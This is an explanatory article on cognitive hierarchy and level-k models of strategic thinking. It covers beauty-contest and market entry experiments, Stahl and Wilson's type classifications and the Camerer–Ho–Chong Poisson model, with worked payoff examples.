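# Cognitive hierarchy models of strategic thinking: how they work and how well they fit beauty-contest and congestion experiments

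## What are cognitive hierarchy models, and what were they made to explain?

Cognitive hierarchy models belong to behavioural game theory, the part of economics that studies how people actually play strategic games, mostly in laboratories and for small sums of money. The models describe people who reason about one another in a limited number of steps, and a player's number of steps is called her level of reasoning. Some players do not reason about the others at all, some work out the best reply to those players, some work out the best reply to players who have reasoned one step, and few go much further. Each model combines a rule for what players at each level choose with a distribution of levels across the population. The term "cognitive hierarchy (CH) model" also refers more narrowly to the version that the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong set out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*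 (2004). The level-k model is an older relative of this version. Economists built both because the standard theory of games predicted behaviour badly in some very simple experiments and surprisingly well in others.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

In economics, a game is any situation in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as her own. Rock-paper-scissors is a game, and so is choosing a route to work. A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what she expects the others to do. A driver who takes the back road because she expects a jam on the motorway is making a best response, even if the motorway turns out to be empty.

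Nash equilibrium is a stricter idea. It is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best response to what the other players actually do. Camerer and colleagues break this into two assumptions. The first is that players are rational, meaning that each forms beliefs about the others and best-responds to those beliefs. The second is that players are mutually consistent, meaning that their beliefs about each other are true. The driver on the back road is rational, but her belief about the motorway is false, so she and the other drivers are not in equilibrium.

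Most of the predictive power of equilibrium comes from the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) point out in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that rationality predicts little without it. Even if everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, any choice is still possible in many games, because some chain of beliefs will justify it.

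Players can come to hold correct beliefs through experience, since people who play similar games many times tend to settle into equilibrium. Someone facing a game for the first time has only her own reasoning to go on, and the reasoning that leads to an equilibrium is often circular, because my best choice depends on yours and yours depends on mine. The game theorist Reinhard Selten, whom Camerer and colleagues quote, thought that people naturally use "a step-by-step reasoning procedure" instead. Cognitive hierarchy models are an attempt to write down such a procedure, and they apply mainly to the first time people play an unfamiliar game.

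### The beauty contest

Much of the argument over these models concerns two laboratory games. In the version of the beauty contest that Nagel (1995) used in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, everyone in a group writes down a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The winner is the person whose number is closest to p times the average of all the numbers, where p is a multiplier that the experimenter announces beforehand, often 2/3. The winner takes a fixed prize, and people who tie for first split it.

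When p is 2/3, the target would be about 67 even if everyone else guessed 100, so there is no point in guessing above 67. If the others see this too, none of them goes above 67, and the target cannot be more than two thirds of that, about 45. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, the ceiling drops to 30, then 20, then 13, and is below 1 after twelve rounds. Only a guess of 0 survives every round.

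Each round of elimination requires one more layer of belief. To rule out guesses above 67, a player only has to understand the rules. To rule out guesses above 45, she must also believe that the others understand the rules. To rule out guesses above 30, she must also believe that the others believe everyone understands the rules.

Nagel also gives a shorter proof that the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which somebody guesses more than 0. Two thirds of the average must be below the highest guess, so whoever made that guess would have had a better chance with a smaller number. That player was not best-responding, so the choices were not an equilibrium. With only two players, the lower guess is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 cannot lose, and players can work this out without a long chain of beliefs.

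### The market entry game

In a market entry game, members of a group decide simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter a market or stay out. The experimenter announces the market's capacity. In the version that Camerer and colleagues analyse, each entrant earns 1 if the number of entrants is at or below capacity and 0 otherwise. Anyone who stays out earns 0.5.

Suppose twelve players face a capacity of 4. If three enter, anyone still outside would do better to enter. If five enter, all five earn nothing, and each would have done better to stay out. With exactly four entrants, nobody wants to switch. Any four of the twelve players can be the entrants, so there are 495 Nash equilibria of this kind. There is also an equilibrium in which every player enters with the same probability.

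Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, use a smoother payoff. Staying out pays v, and entering pays v + r(c − m), where c is the capacity, m is the number of entrants, and r is the amount by which each extra entrant lowers every entrant's payoff. In the equilibrium where all N players behave alike, each enters with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1). For twelve players and a capacity of 4, that is 3/11, or about 3.3 entrants on average. The game has many other equilibria, in some of which only a few players randomise, but in all of them the expected number of entrants lies between c − 1 and c. The theory therefore gives a firm prediction for the total number of entrants but almost none for any particular player.

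The market entry game is a simple congestion game, in which an option's payoff to each user falls as more people choose it. Entering becomes less rewarding as more people enter, while the payoff from staying out does not change. Duffy and Hopkins mention driving on a road and going to a bar as everyday cases with the same structure. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, proved that a broad class of congestion games always has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

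### The puzzle

When a group plays the 2/3 contest for the first time, the average guess is typically between 20 and 35, according to Camerer and colleagues, and it was 36.73 in Nagel's sessions. The equilibrium guess is 0. When a group plays an entry game for the first time, the number of entrants is close to capacity, as equilibrium predicts, whether the capacity is small or large, even though the players cannot talk and have had no chance to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ran pilot experiments of this kind, wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". The same theory is far off in one game and nearly right in the other, so we can't explain both results by saying that people are too limited for equilibrium, or that they are clever enough for it. Duffy and Hopkins stress that individual players in earlier entry experiments did not behave as any Nash equilibrium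 requires, even where the average was right. The number of entrants may be close to capacity for reasons that have little to do with equilibrium reasoning.

### Levels of reasoning, worked by hand

A level-0 player does not reason about the others. Modellers usually assume that she picks every option with equal probability, so in the beauty contest level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0, and two thirds of 50 is 33. (Strictly, her best response is a little lower, because her own guess pulls the average down.)

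From level 2 up, the two models differ in what a player believes about the others' levels. In the level-k model, a level-k player believes that everyone else is at level k − 1. In the CH model, she believes that the others are spread over levels 0 to k − 1 in their true relative proportions.

A level-2 player in the level-k model therefore expects everyone else to guess 33, and guesses 22. In the CH model, her guess depends on the mix of level-0 and level-1 players. If there are two level-0 players for every three level-1 players, she expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

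The same steps work for the entry game with twelve players and a capacity of 4, and none of the players solves for an equilibrium. A level-0 player enters with probability one half. A level-1 player expects five or six of the other eleven to enter, which is too many, so she stays out. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects all the others to stay out, so she enters. A level-2 player in the CH model, who again assumes two level-0 players for every three level-1 players, expects about two of the other eleven to enter, so she enters too.

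Both models keep the assumption that people best-respond to their beliefs but drop the assumption that those beliefs are correct. A level-2 player, for example, best-responds to a population that leaves out everyone who reasons as many steps ahead as she does, or more. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people persistently overrate their skill relative to others. Crawford and colleagues treat level 0 mainly as a level-1 player's picture of other people, and do not assume that level-0 players exist. Estimates of the share of real level-0 players are usually small or zero.

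### Given levels and chosen levels

In both models a person's level is an exogenous type, meaning that the model assigns it and the person does not choose it. (Economists also use "type" for a player's private information, which is a separate meaning.) The modeller draws each person's level from a distribution, and a player assigned level 1 reasons one step.

Alternatively, the player could choose how deeply to think. She would take another step as long as she expected the gain to be worth the effort, so a bigger prize or an easier game would lead her to think further. Camerer and colleagues left this to later work but suggested that such a model would probably do better than theirs.

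Why people stop at a particular level is a separate question. Camerer and colleagues attribute it partly to the limits of working memory, which make each further step harder to compute. Crawford and colleagues think people stop early mainly because they do not expect others to go further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. If Crawford and colleagues are right, a low level often reflects what a player expects of others and is little evidence of the player's own ability. For example, a game theorist who knows that the equilibrium is 0 but expects the other players to guess 33 will guess 22, as a level-2 player would.

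### From Keynes to the laboratory

The idea of ranking people by how many steps ahead they think is much older than the experiments. Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), argued that professional investors attend less to what an investment is really worth than to what the market will pay for it a few months later. He compared them to entrants in newspaper competitions who had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, with the prize going to whoever came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. An entrant who wants to win has to predict the others' choices rather than follow her own taste. Knowing which faces most people really like is not enough, because the others are also trying to guess. Investors, Keynes wrote, have "reached the third degree", where they anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be,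 and he believed that some practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees". The beauty-contest game takes its name from this passage.

Nagel noticed that Keynes's competition would be a poor way to measure how many steps of reasoning people use. Its target is the average itself, so p equals 1. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess 50, and so should a player who expects the others to reason that way, so players at every level guess the same number. When p is 2/3, each step of reasoning leads to a different number, and an experimenter can look for those numbers in the guesses.

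*A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (Bühren, Frank and Nagel, 2012) credits the game to a forgotten inventor, Alain Ledoux, who used it in a French puzzle magazine in 1981 to break a tie among some 4,000 readers. Nagel learned the game from Roger Guesnerie's demonstration in a game-theory class and was the first to run it in a laboratory. Her Bonn discussion paper, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* (1993), already explained first-round guesses by assuming types of players who use finitely many steps of reasoning.

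At almost the same time, the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson were working on the same idea with different games, in which two players each choose a row or column of a small payoff table. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) reported that some subjects reasoned one or two steps deep and others played the equilibrium strategy. Their follow-up, *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), sorts people into five boundedly rational types according to their beliefs about the other players and how well they find the best choice given those beliefs. Crawford and colleagues credit Nagel together with Stahl and Wilson as the first to propose level-k models, apart from Keynes.

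None of this early work dealt with entry games. In 2004, Camerer and colleagues argued that a single model, in which people reason about 1.5 steps on average, explains both the guesses near 30 in the beauty contest and the close match between entrants and capacity in entry games, which had astonished Kahneman.

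## How does the Stahl–Wilson model work, and what did their experiments find?

A single guess in a beauty contest reveals little about how a person thinks. Someone who guesses 22 may be reasoning two steps ahead or may just like the number. Stahl and Wilson had each person play a series of different small games, to look for one way of thinking that could explain all of that person's choices. They also allowed for mistakes, because a theory that predicts exactly one choice in every game fails if anyone marks the wrong option.

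### The games

In each game, two players each choose one of three options at the same time. The games are symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and payoffs. The game below is an invented example. The rows are a player's own options, the columns are the other player's, and the numbers are the player's own payoffs in points.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
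| **Pick A** | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| **Pick B** | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| **Pick C** | 15 | 60 | 30 |

The best response to A is B, which pays 90. The best response to both B and C is C, so the only Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises is for both players to pick C. They earn 30 each, although they would earn 60 each if both picked A.

### Noisy best responses

People make mistakes, and they make more of them when the mistakes cost little. The logit response is a formula for this. If a player expects a payoff of u(A) from option A, u(B) from option B and u(C) from option C, she picks A with probability

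P(A) = exp(λ·u(A)) / [exp(λ·u(A)) + exp(λ·u(B)) + exp(λ·u(C))]

and the same formula, with the letters changed, gives the probabilities of B and C. The number λ is her precision. When λ is 0 she picks every option with equal probability, and as λ grows her behaviour approaches an exact best response. For any λ above 0, an option with a higher expected payoff is always likelier than one with a lower expected payoff.

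Only the differences between payoffs affect the choice probabilities. With a precision (λ) of 0.2, an option that pays 5 points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that pays 10 points more is about 7.4 times as likely. The payoff units also matter, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) stress in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 makes the same player look far more precise unless λ is divided by 100, so researchers have to convert payoffs to a common currency before comparing precisions across experiments.

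### The 1994 model

The core of the 1994 model has three levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown call it the quantal level-k model ("quantal" refers to the noisy responses) and found that it generally predicted play better than its main rivals.

A level-0 player picks A, B or C with equal probability. Stahl (2003), in *Mixture Models of Individual Heterogeneity*, describes her as having no understanding of the game, and so no reason to prefer one option to another. In this model, level 0 is both a group of real people, whose share the researchers try to estimate, and a type of player that others imagine they may face.

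A level-1 player believes that the other player is at level 0. In the invented game, she therefore expects average payoffs of 45 from A, 40 from B and 35 from C. With a precision of 0.2, she picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, according to the logit formula.

A level-2 player gives a logit response to the choices she expects from the lower levels. She expects those choices to be a logit response to level 0, with a precision that may differ from level-1 players' actual precision. If she attributes a precision of 0.2 to them, she expects A 67% of the time, calculates payoffs of about 54, 65 and 27 for her own options, and mostly picks B. If she thinks they are much more erratic, with a precision of only 0.02, she expects an almost even spread of choices, calculates payoffs of about 46, 43 and 34, and mostly picks A, as a level-1 player would.

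The model has five parameters:

- the share of level-1 players
- the share of level-2 players (level 0 gets whatever is left)
- the precision with which level-1 players respond
- the precision with which level-2 players respond
- the precision that level-2 players attribute to others.

The last parameter could describe what a level-2 player thinks of level-1 players alone, or it could stand for a belief that the others are a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, because mixing in level-0 players, who choose at random, makes the group look less precise. Stahl and Wilson preferred the mixture reading. Wright and Leyton-Brown later fitted the model to choices from ten experiments, with payoffs converted to cents, and estimated that level-1 players had a precision of 0.16 while level-2 players attributed only 0.05 to them. People who reason two steps may really underrate others this much. But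 the estimate may also be low because the model has no other way to represent players who respond to all the lower levels at once, as players do in the CH model.

Stahl and Wilson also estimated a larger version of the model that adds a naive Nash type, a player who expects everyone else to play the equilibrium and responds to that belief with some noise. Such a player is naive because the others mostly do not play the equilibrium.

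### The five types of 1995

In *On Players′ Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson extended the list to five types. Level 0, level 1, level 2 and naive Nash come from their 1994 model. They added the worldly type, who believes that some of the others play the equilibrium exactly and that the rest are noisy level-1 players. The worldly type has three unknown parameters: the share of equilibrium players she expects, the precision she attributes to the level-1 players, and her own precision.

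The table applies the five types to the invented game. Every precision is 0.2, and the worldly player thinks 30% of the others play the equilibrium.

| Type | What she expects from the other player | Expected payoff of A, B, C | Likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | No expectation | None | A, B and C equally likely |
| Level 1 | A, B and C equally likely | 45, 40, 35 | A (67%) |
| Level 2 | A 67%, B 24%, C 9% | 54, 65, 27 | B (89%) |
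| Naive Nash | C for certain | 25, 15, 30 | C (71%) |
| Worldly | C for certain from 30% of players, level-1 play from the rest | 46, 50, 28 | B (70%) |

The naive Nash player picks C less reliably than the level-2 player picks B, although both have the same precision, because her mistakes lose her fewer points. If the other player picks C, she loses only 5 points by choosing A instead. A level-2 player who chooses A instead of B expects to lose more than 10.

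The worldly type is the most flexible of the five in fitting the data. In this game, her best choice is B if she thinks that fewer than about half of the others play the equilibrium, A if she thinks the share is between about half and 84%, and C if she thinks it is above 84%. A researcher can therefore make her prefer any of the three options by choosing the share to suit the data, although it has to be the same in all the games.

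*On Players′ Models of Other Players* compared these five types with a sixth, the rational-expectations type. This player knows how the whole population will choose, mistakes included, and responds to that. Her beliefs are correct, as equilibrium theory requires, but she plays the equilibrium only if the others do.

### The experiments

In the 1994 experiment, 40 people each played 10 games, producing 400 choices. In the 1995 experiment, 48 people each played 12 games, producing 576 choices. According to Crawford and colleagues, the experimenters paired people randomly and anonymously and gave them no feedback between games, so that each choice was as close as possible to a first reaction. Crawford and colleagues think subjects rarely had a sudden insight partway through. But Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, note that Stahl and Wilson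 let people change their earlier choices, so anyone who did have an insight could apply it to all the games.

Each point earned in a game gave a player a 1% chance of winning that game's prize, so 60 points gave a 60% chance. According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, a point was worth 2.5 cents on average in 1994 and 2 cents in 1995, which implies prizes of $2.50 and $2. Paying in chances should in theory stop people from playing safe, since the only possible results are winning and not winning, and everyone wants the higher chance of winning. The stakes were small. A level-1 player who picked B instead of A in the invented game would lose about 10 cents.

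The experimenters needed many games because a single 3×3 game has only three options, too few to separate six types. In the invented game, for example, level-2 and worldly players both favour B. Over ten games, a person can produce 59,049 different patterns of choices, and Stahl explains that the games must vary enough for each type to have its own pattern. The researchers then found the shares and precisions that made the observed patterns most probable.

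### Which types they found

Stahl and Wilson used their estimates to calculate the probability that each participant belonged to each type, given all of that person's choices. In 1994 they could assign 35 of the 40 participants to a single type with a probability of at least 90%. Of these, 18 were level 2, nine were naive Nash and eight were level 1. The estimated share of level-0 players was 0%.

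In 1995 the same procedure assigned 38 of the 48 people to a type with more than 90% probability. Crawford and colleagues list these as 17 worldly players, nine at level 1, six at level 0, five naive Nash and only one at level 2. (They give the total as 40 people, but Stahl gives 48, which matches the 576 choices over 12 games.) Stahl and Wilson estimated that 17% of the population were level-0 players, with a confidence interval from 6% to 30%.

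That interval is wide mostly because the sample had only 48 people. Even if we knew for certain that eight of them were at level 0, the usual margin of error would put the population share between about 6% and 27%. The same rough calculation for the 17 worldly players gives a share between 22% and 49%, without accounting for any doubt about whether they were really worldly.

Level 2 was the most common type in 1994, but almost nobody was classified as level 2 in 1995. The two groups of subjects probably didn't think so differently. More likely, the 1995 model classified as worldly the people whom the 1994 model would have put at level 2. Like a level-2 player, a worldly player responds to noisy level-1 players, and when she thinks few others play the equilibrium, she chooses much as a level-2 player does. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, meaning that it captures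 accidents of this data set along with real behaviour. Its beliefs depend on numbers estimated from the subjects' own choices, so a worldly player would have to know something about the other subjects that the researchers learned only afterwards. Crawford and colleagues find the 1994 estimates more in line with other studies.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues provide some independent support for this view. They gave different people 18 asymmetric two-player games and fitted nine types, none of them worldly. Judging by choices alone, levels 1 and 2 were among the most common types, though the researchers could not use these games to distinguish level-1 players from optimists, who chase the highest possible payoff.

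The subjects may also have contributed to the odd 1995 results. They were fourth- and fifth-year undergraduates in finance and accounting, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call an unusual pool. Nash equilibrium with random error usually predicted worse than the behavioural models, but it did surprisingly well on these students' choices. A group with more people who play the equilibrium, or who expect others to play it, would push the estimates toward the naive Nash and worldly types.

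Most people fit one type with more than 90% probability, and Stahl argues that this would hardly have happened if the model were not capturing a significant part of what people do. But the probability only compares the types on the researchers' list. A person who follows some other rule is still assigned to the closest listed type, possibly with high confidence. Crawford and colleagues warn that with so few options per game, even a perfect fit may not distinguish a type from a similar one that the researchers left out. Level 2 in 1994 may be an example, since many of its members seem to have moved to other types as soon as the list grew.

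### Nobody with rational expectations

In 1995, Stahl and Wilson tested whether the share of rational-expectations players was zero, and they could not reject that hypothesis. Stahl reports that the test had adequate power to detect such players, without which the result would mean little.

In the invented game, a rational-expectations player would choose differently from a worldly one. If the 38 people whom Stahl and Wilson classified in 1995 played it with the beliefs and precisions in the table above, about 38% of their choices would be A, 45% B and 17% C. Against that population, A earns about 50 points, B 43 and C 38, so the rational-expectations player favours A. The worldly player favours B because her beliefs about the others leave out people like herself. The group includes 17 worldly players, most of whom would choose B, and B does badly against B.

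Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for a similar type, which they call Sophisticated, and used their own subjects' actual choices to estimate what its members would expect others to do. They too concluded that few people understood others in a way that went beyond simple rules. A large group of people with correct beliefs would undermine the assumption, shared by this whole family of models, that everyone underestimates how far the others think.

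### The mistake in the 1994 shares

Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in a footnote that the type shares published in 1994 sum to more than 1, so they cannot all be right. They mention this as one reason their own estimates from the same choices came out differently.

The mistake affects the level-0 share most. In the model, that share is whatever remains after the other types' shares are subtracted from 1, so if those add up to more than 1, nothing is left for level 0. The 0% may therefore be a result of the mistake, which makes it poor evidence that level-0 players do not exist.

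The classification of individuals is probably safer, because it depends much more on what each person chose than on the shares. In the invented game, a level-2 player picks B about 89% of the time and a level-1 player 24% of the time, so each choice of B multiplies the odds that a player is level 2 rather than level 1 by about 3.6. Five such choices in similar games would raise those odds more than 600-fold, which a modest error in the shares could not reverse. Such an error could change the classification of people whose choices fitted two types about equally well.

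The faulty estimates do not affect the model or the 400 choices, both of which Wright and Leyton-Brown used. They found that the 1994 data was an outlier among the ten sets they studied. When they fitted another model to it, the distribution of plausible parameter values was wider than for any other set and had several separate peaks, possibly because there were so few choices. It is therefore safest to say that many of the 1994 players were level 2, without giving an exact share.

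### Later work with Haruvy

Stahl and Wilson later worked with the economist Ernan Haruvy on why people of the same type do not all make the same choice (Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson 2001, *Modeling And Testing For Heterogeneity In Observed Strategic Behavior*). In the earlier models, everyone at level 1 holds the same belief, and their choices differ only because of noise in how they respond to it. The 2001 paper compares this with a model in which people of the same type hold slightly different beliefs, scattered around a typical one.

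The two explanations can account for the same choice. A level-1 player in the invented game who thinks all three options are equally likely should pick A, and picks B only by mistake. Another level-1 player might put a probability of one half on A and a quarter each on B and C. Her expected payoff is 52.5 from B and 48.75 from A, so B is correct given her beliefs. A researcher who assumes that all level-1 players have the same beliefs would record her choice as an error.

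The 2001 data consist of 869 choices by about 58 people across 15 games. The estimated share of level-0 players was between 6% and 16%, depending on the version of the model. These estimates are within the 1995 interval but below its central estimate of 17%.

The 1995 estimate of the share of level-0 players may have been too high, because a mostly consistent person who made a few baffling choices could look like someone who chose at random throughout. Stahl describes a refit of the 1995 choices in which each person follows her own type 95% of the time and otherwise behaves like a type picked at random. This version fitted significantly better and lowered the estimated share of level-0 players.

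Haruvy and Stahl also compared two error models for the naive Nash type. In the logit model, mistakes that lose little payoff are more common than those that lose a lot. In the other, every wrong option is equally likely. Stahl reports that the logit model fitted much better. In games with several equilibria, the best-fitting naive Nash player treated every equilibrium option as equally likely and responded to that belief. This fitted much better than any rule for choosing one equilibrium as the obvious one.

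Adding more types did not always help. Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson looked for people who choose the option with the best worst case, which in the invented game is A, because it never pays less than 25. They could not reject the possibility that there were none. Haruvy and Stahl got the same result for two other types, one that always plays the best-paying equilibrium and one that always plays the least risky one. Stahl takes these failures as a sign that the method does not support every type a researcher proposes.

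## How does the Camerer–Ho–Chong model work?

Each type Stahl and Wilson added to their list brought new parameters. Camerer and colleagues wanted a model that anyone could apply to a new game as mechanically as Nash equilibrium. Their model has one rule for every player above level 0 and one unknown number, τ (tau), the average level in the population.

### The rules

Let f(k) be the share of the population at level k. A level-0 player picks each of her options with equal probability. A player at any higher level k believes that the share of level-h players among the others is

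g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for every h below k,

and 0 for level k and above. She therefore thinks that the lower levels make up the whole population.

She uses these shares to work out how likely the others are to choose each option. She then calculates the expected payoff of each option open to her and picks the best one, choosing with equal probability among any that tie. Players above level 0 make no errors in choosing, unlike the players in Stahl and Wilson's model. Camerer and colleagues considered adding noisy responses but found that the extra parameter generally improved the fit only a little.

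The modeller solves the game from the bottom up. Level 0's choices determine level 1's, the choices of levels 0 and 1 determine level 2's, and so on until the remaining levels hold too few people to matter. Weighting each level's choices by its share of the population then gives exactly one overall prediction, even in a game with many equilibria. Every option has some chance of being picked, because level-0 players sometimes choose each one.

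### Why a Poisson distribution?

The model still needs the shares f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. If limited working memory is what stops people, fewer and fewer of them should go on to the next step as k rises. Camerer and colleagues express this by assuming that the ratio of each level's share to the share of the level below, f(k)/f(k − 1), is proportional to 1/k. Calling the constant of proportionality τ gives

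f(1) = τ·f(0), f(2) = (τ/2)·f(1) = (τ²/2)·f(0), f(3) = (τ/3)·f(2) = (τ³/6)·f(0),

and in general f(k) = (τ^k/k!)·f(0). The shares must add up to 1, and the sum 1 + τ + τ²/2 + τ³/6 + … equals e^τ, so f(0) must be e^(−τ). The result is the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ)·τ^k / k!,

whose mean and variance are both τ.

In an earlier working paper, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, the same economists called this assumption a simple axiom about working memory. But the memory argument supports only a ratio that falls as k rises, and many distributions have that property. Using exactly 1/k is a convenience, which they checked against data. When they let the shares of levels 0 to 7 vary freely, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed choices) improved by less than 1% in four of five data sets. Their follow-up, *Cognitive Hierarchy*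 (2005), also found only a marginal gain from a free distribution.

Simple guesses about the share of players at each level can narrow down τ without experimental data. If level 1 is the most common level, τ lies between 1 and 2. If levels 0 and 2 are equally common, τ is √2, or about 1.41. If levels 0 and 1 together are twice as common as level 2, τ is the golden ratio, about 1.62. Camerer and colleagues don't find any of these guesses more compelling than the others. They recommend 1.5 as an all-purpose value because it is close to their estimates from many experiments.

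With τ at 1.5, the population looks like this:

| Level | Share of population | Her beliefs about levels 0, 1, 2, 3 (CH model) | Players she misplaces (CH model) | Players she misplaces (level-k model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | None | – | – |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 25% | 40%, 60% | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 13% | 28%, 41%, 31% | 19% | 75% |
| 4 | 5% | 24%, 36%, 27%, 13% | 7% | 87% |

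Only about 2% of players are above level 4. The last two columns give the share of the population that would have to change levels for the player's beliefs to be true, assuming the true shares are the same in both models.

### Why players look only downwards

The table shows why Camerer and colleagues preferred their version to the level-k model. In the CH model, players who do more steps of reasoning have more accurate beliefs, because they leave out fewer people. In the level-k model, a level-4 player thinks everyone else is at level 3, although only 13% of people are. From level 2 upwards, a level-k player's beliefs become less accurate with each further step of reasoning.

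High-level players in the CH model have accurate beliefs, so they gain little from another step of thinking. Level-4 and level-5 players, for example, have nearly the same beliefs, so they usually make the same choice and earn the same amount. Camerer and colleagues thought this could help explain limited reasoning as a trade-off between effort and reward.

Besides overconfidence, Camerer and colleagues give two reasons for restricting beliefs to lower levels. First, people have limited mental capacity and do not always understand its limits, so a player may not imagine anyone above her own level. Second, leaving out players at her own level keeps the model easy to solve. If level-2 players knew about other level-2 players, each one's best choice would depend on the others' choices, and the modeller would have to find an equilibrium within every level. Koriyama and Ozkes (2020), in *Inclusive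 Cognitive Hierarchy*, call the restriction "strong overconfidence" and study a model in which players allow for others at their own level.

Recent evidence suggests that many people do not assume that their opponents reason fewer steps than they do. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) asked participants how much they valued playing each of two games. In the first, the opponent had an option that was best whatever the participant did, so a participant who believed the opponent was rational could predict the opponent's choice. They designed the second so that a participant who held this belief and also thought the opponent reasoned fewer steps than she did would value it more. A participant who suspected that the opponent reasoned further than she could follow might prefer the first game. About half of the choices did not fit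 the assumption that opponents reason fewer steps, and the figure was 64% among participants who believed their opponents were rational. The test was lenient, since it allowed level-1 players to use almost any rule based on their own payoffs. The results count against the level-k model as much as the CH model.

Chong, Ho and Camerer (2016) relaxed the beliefs in another way, by raising the true share of each lower level to a power α before turning the shares into beliefs. When α is 1, this is the CH model. With α at 2 and τ at 1.5, a level-2 player would think that 31% of the others were at level 0 and 69% at level 1, instead of 40% and 60%. As α grows without limit, she comes to believe that everyone is at the most common lower level, much as people stereotype a group by its most typical member. The 2016 model also replaces the purely random level 0 with one that tends to avoid options that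 can turn out to be the worst available. It described behaviour better than either the CH model or the level-k model.

### A worked example

In the next game, from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the row player has four options and the column player has two. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 45, 66 | 82, 31 |
| **TM** | 22, 14 | 57, 55 |
| **BM** | 30, 42 | 28, 37 |
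| **B** | 15, 60 | 61, 88 |

T is a dominant option for the row player, meaning it gives her the highest payoff whatever the column player does. A column player who realises this should choose L, which has a payoff of 66 against T, compared with 31 for R. The only equilibrium is T and L.

In the CH model, every row player above level 0 picks T. With τ at 1.5, these players make up 78% of row players. A quarter of the level-0 players also pick T, which brings the predicted total to about 83%. In the experiment, 92% of row players chose T.

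A level-1 column player expects all four rows to be equally likely, so L is worth 45.5 to her on average and R is worth 52.75. She picks R. A level-2 column player thinks that 40% of row players choose at random and the other 60% choose T. This makes L worth 57.8 and R worth 39.7, so she picks L. Higher-level players expect even more row players to choose T, so they also pick L. The model therefore predicts that all level-1 players and half of level-0 players will choose R, which is 45% of column players (the rounded shares are 33% and 11%). In the experiment, 36% chose R, while equilibrium theory predicts that nobody will.

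Camerer and colleagues picked this game because the CH model's advantage over equilibrium was typical of the games in that data set. They describe the 45% as the prediction for τ = 1.73, their estimate from the whole data set, but it matches τ = 1.5. At 1.73 the prediction would be about 40%, which is closer to what people did.

The example is good evidence against equilibrium, but it doesn't distinguish the CH model from the level-k model. With the same shares of players at each level, the level-k model makes identical predictions here, because a level-2 column player who expects everyone to choose T also picks L. The row players' mistakes don't look random. The CH model predicts that about 6% of row players will choose each of the three bad options, but all of the 8% who avoided T chose B. B can lead to the highest combined payoff, 61 and 88, so these players may have been trying to do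 well for both sides.

### Once a level reaches equilibrium, higher levels stay there

Suppose that in a symmetric two-player game, the level-k players all choose an option s, and that both players choosing s is an equilibrium. Then everyone above level k chooses s too. The proof takes three steps:

1. Level-k players choose s because it is the best reply to the mixture of levels 0 to k − 1. It must be strictly the best, since players who face a tie split their choices.
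2. A level-(k + 1) player faces the same mixture, in the same proportions, plus some level-k players, who all choose s. No option does better than s against those extra players, because s is an equilibrium.
3. Her expected payoff from any option is a weighted average of its payoff against the old mixture and its payoff against the extra players. Since s is strictly best against the mixture and at least as good as anything else against the extra players, it has the highest average.

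She therefore chooses s, and the same argument applies to each level above her. Nothing in the proof depends on the Poisson distribution.

In a game with two different roles, such as the 4×2 game above, the level-k players in both roles must have reached their part of the equilibrium. If the column players have not, step 2 fails for the row players. In games with three or more players, a player may face one opponent who chooses s and another who does not, and the proof does not cover that case.

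### What happens as τ grows

A larger τ means that more people reason many steps ahead, and it also changes what players believe about each other. With τ at 1.5, a level-3 player thinks 31% of the others are at level 2, but with τ at 20 she thinks 90% are. When τ is very large, a player at any given level acts as if almost everyone were exactly one level below her, as in the level-k model.

When τ is large, the model approximates the repeated deletion of dominated options, which leads to 0 in the beauty contest. A level-1 player expects her opponents to choose every option with some probability, so she never chooses one that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Level-2 players think they face almost only level-1 players, so they avoid options that become dominated once the first ones are deleted. Level-3 players go one round further, and so on. Camerer and colleagues conclude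 that if a finite number of these deletions leads to an equilibrium, the model's prediction converges to that equilibrium as τ grows.

Another game from Costa-Gomes and colleagues shows how large τ may have to be:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 53, 86 | 24, 19 |
| **Middle** | 79, 57 | 42, 73 |
| **Bottom** | 28, 23 | 71, 50 |

Middle always gives the row player a higher payoff than Top. Once Top is deleted, Right always gives the column player a higher payoff than Left, and once Left is deleted, Bottom gives the row player a higher payoff than Middle. The row player finds the equilibrium, Bottom and Right, after three rounds of deletion.

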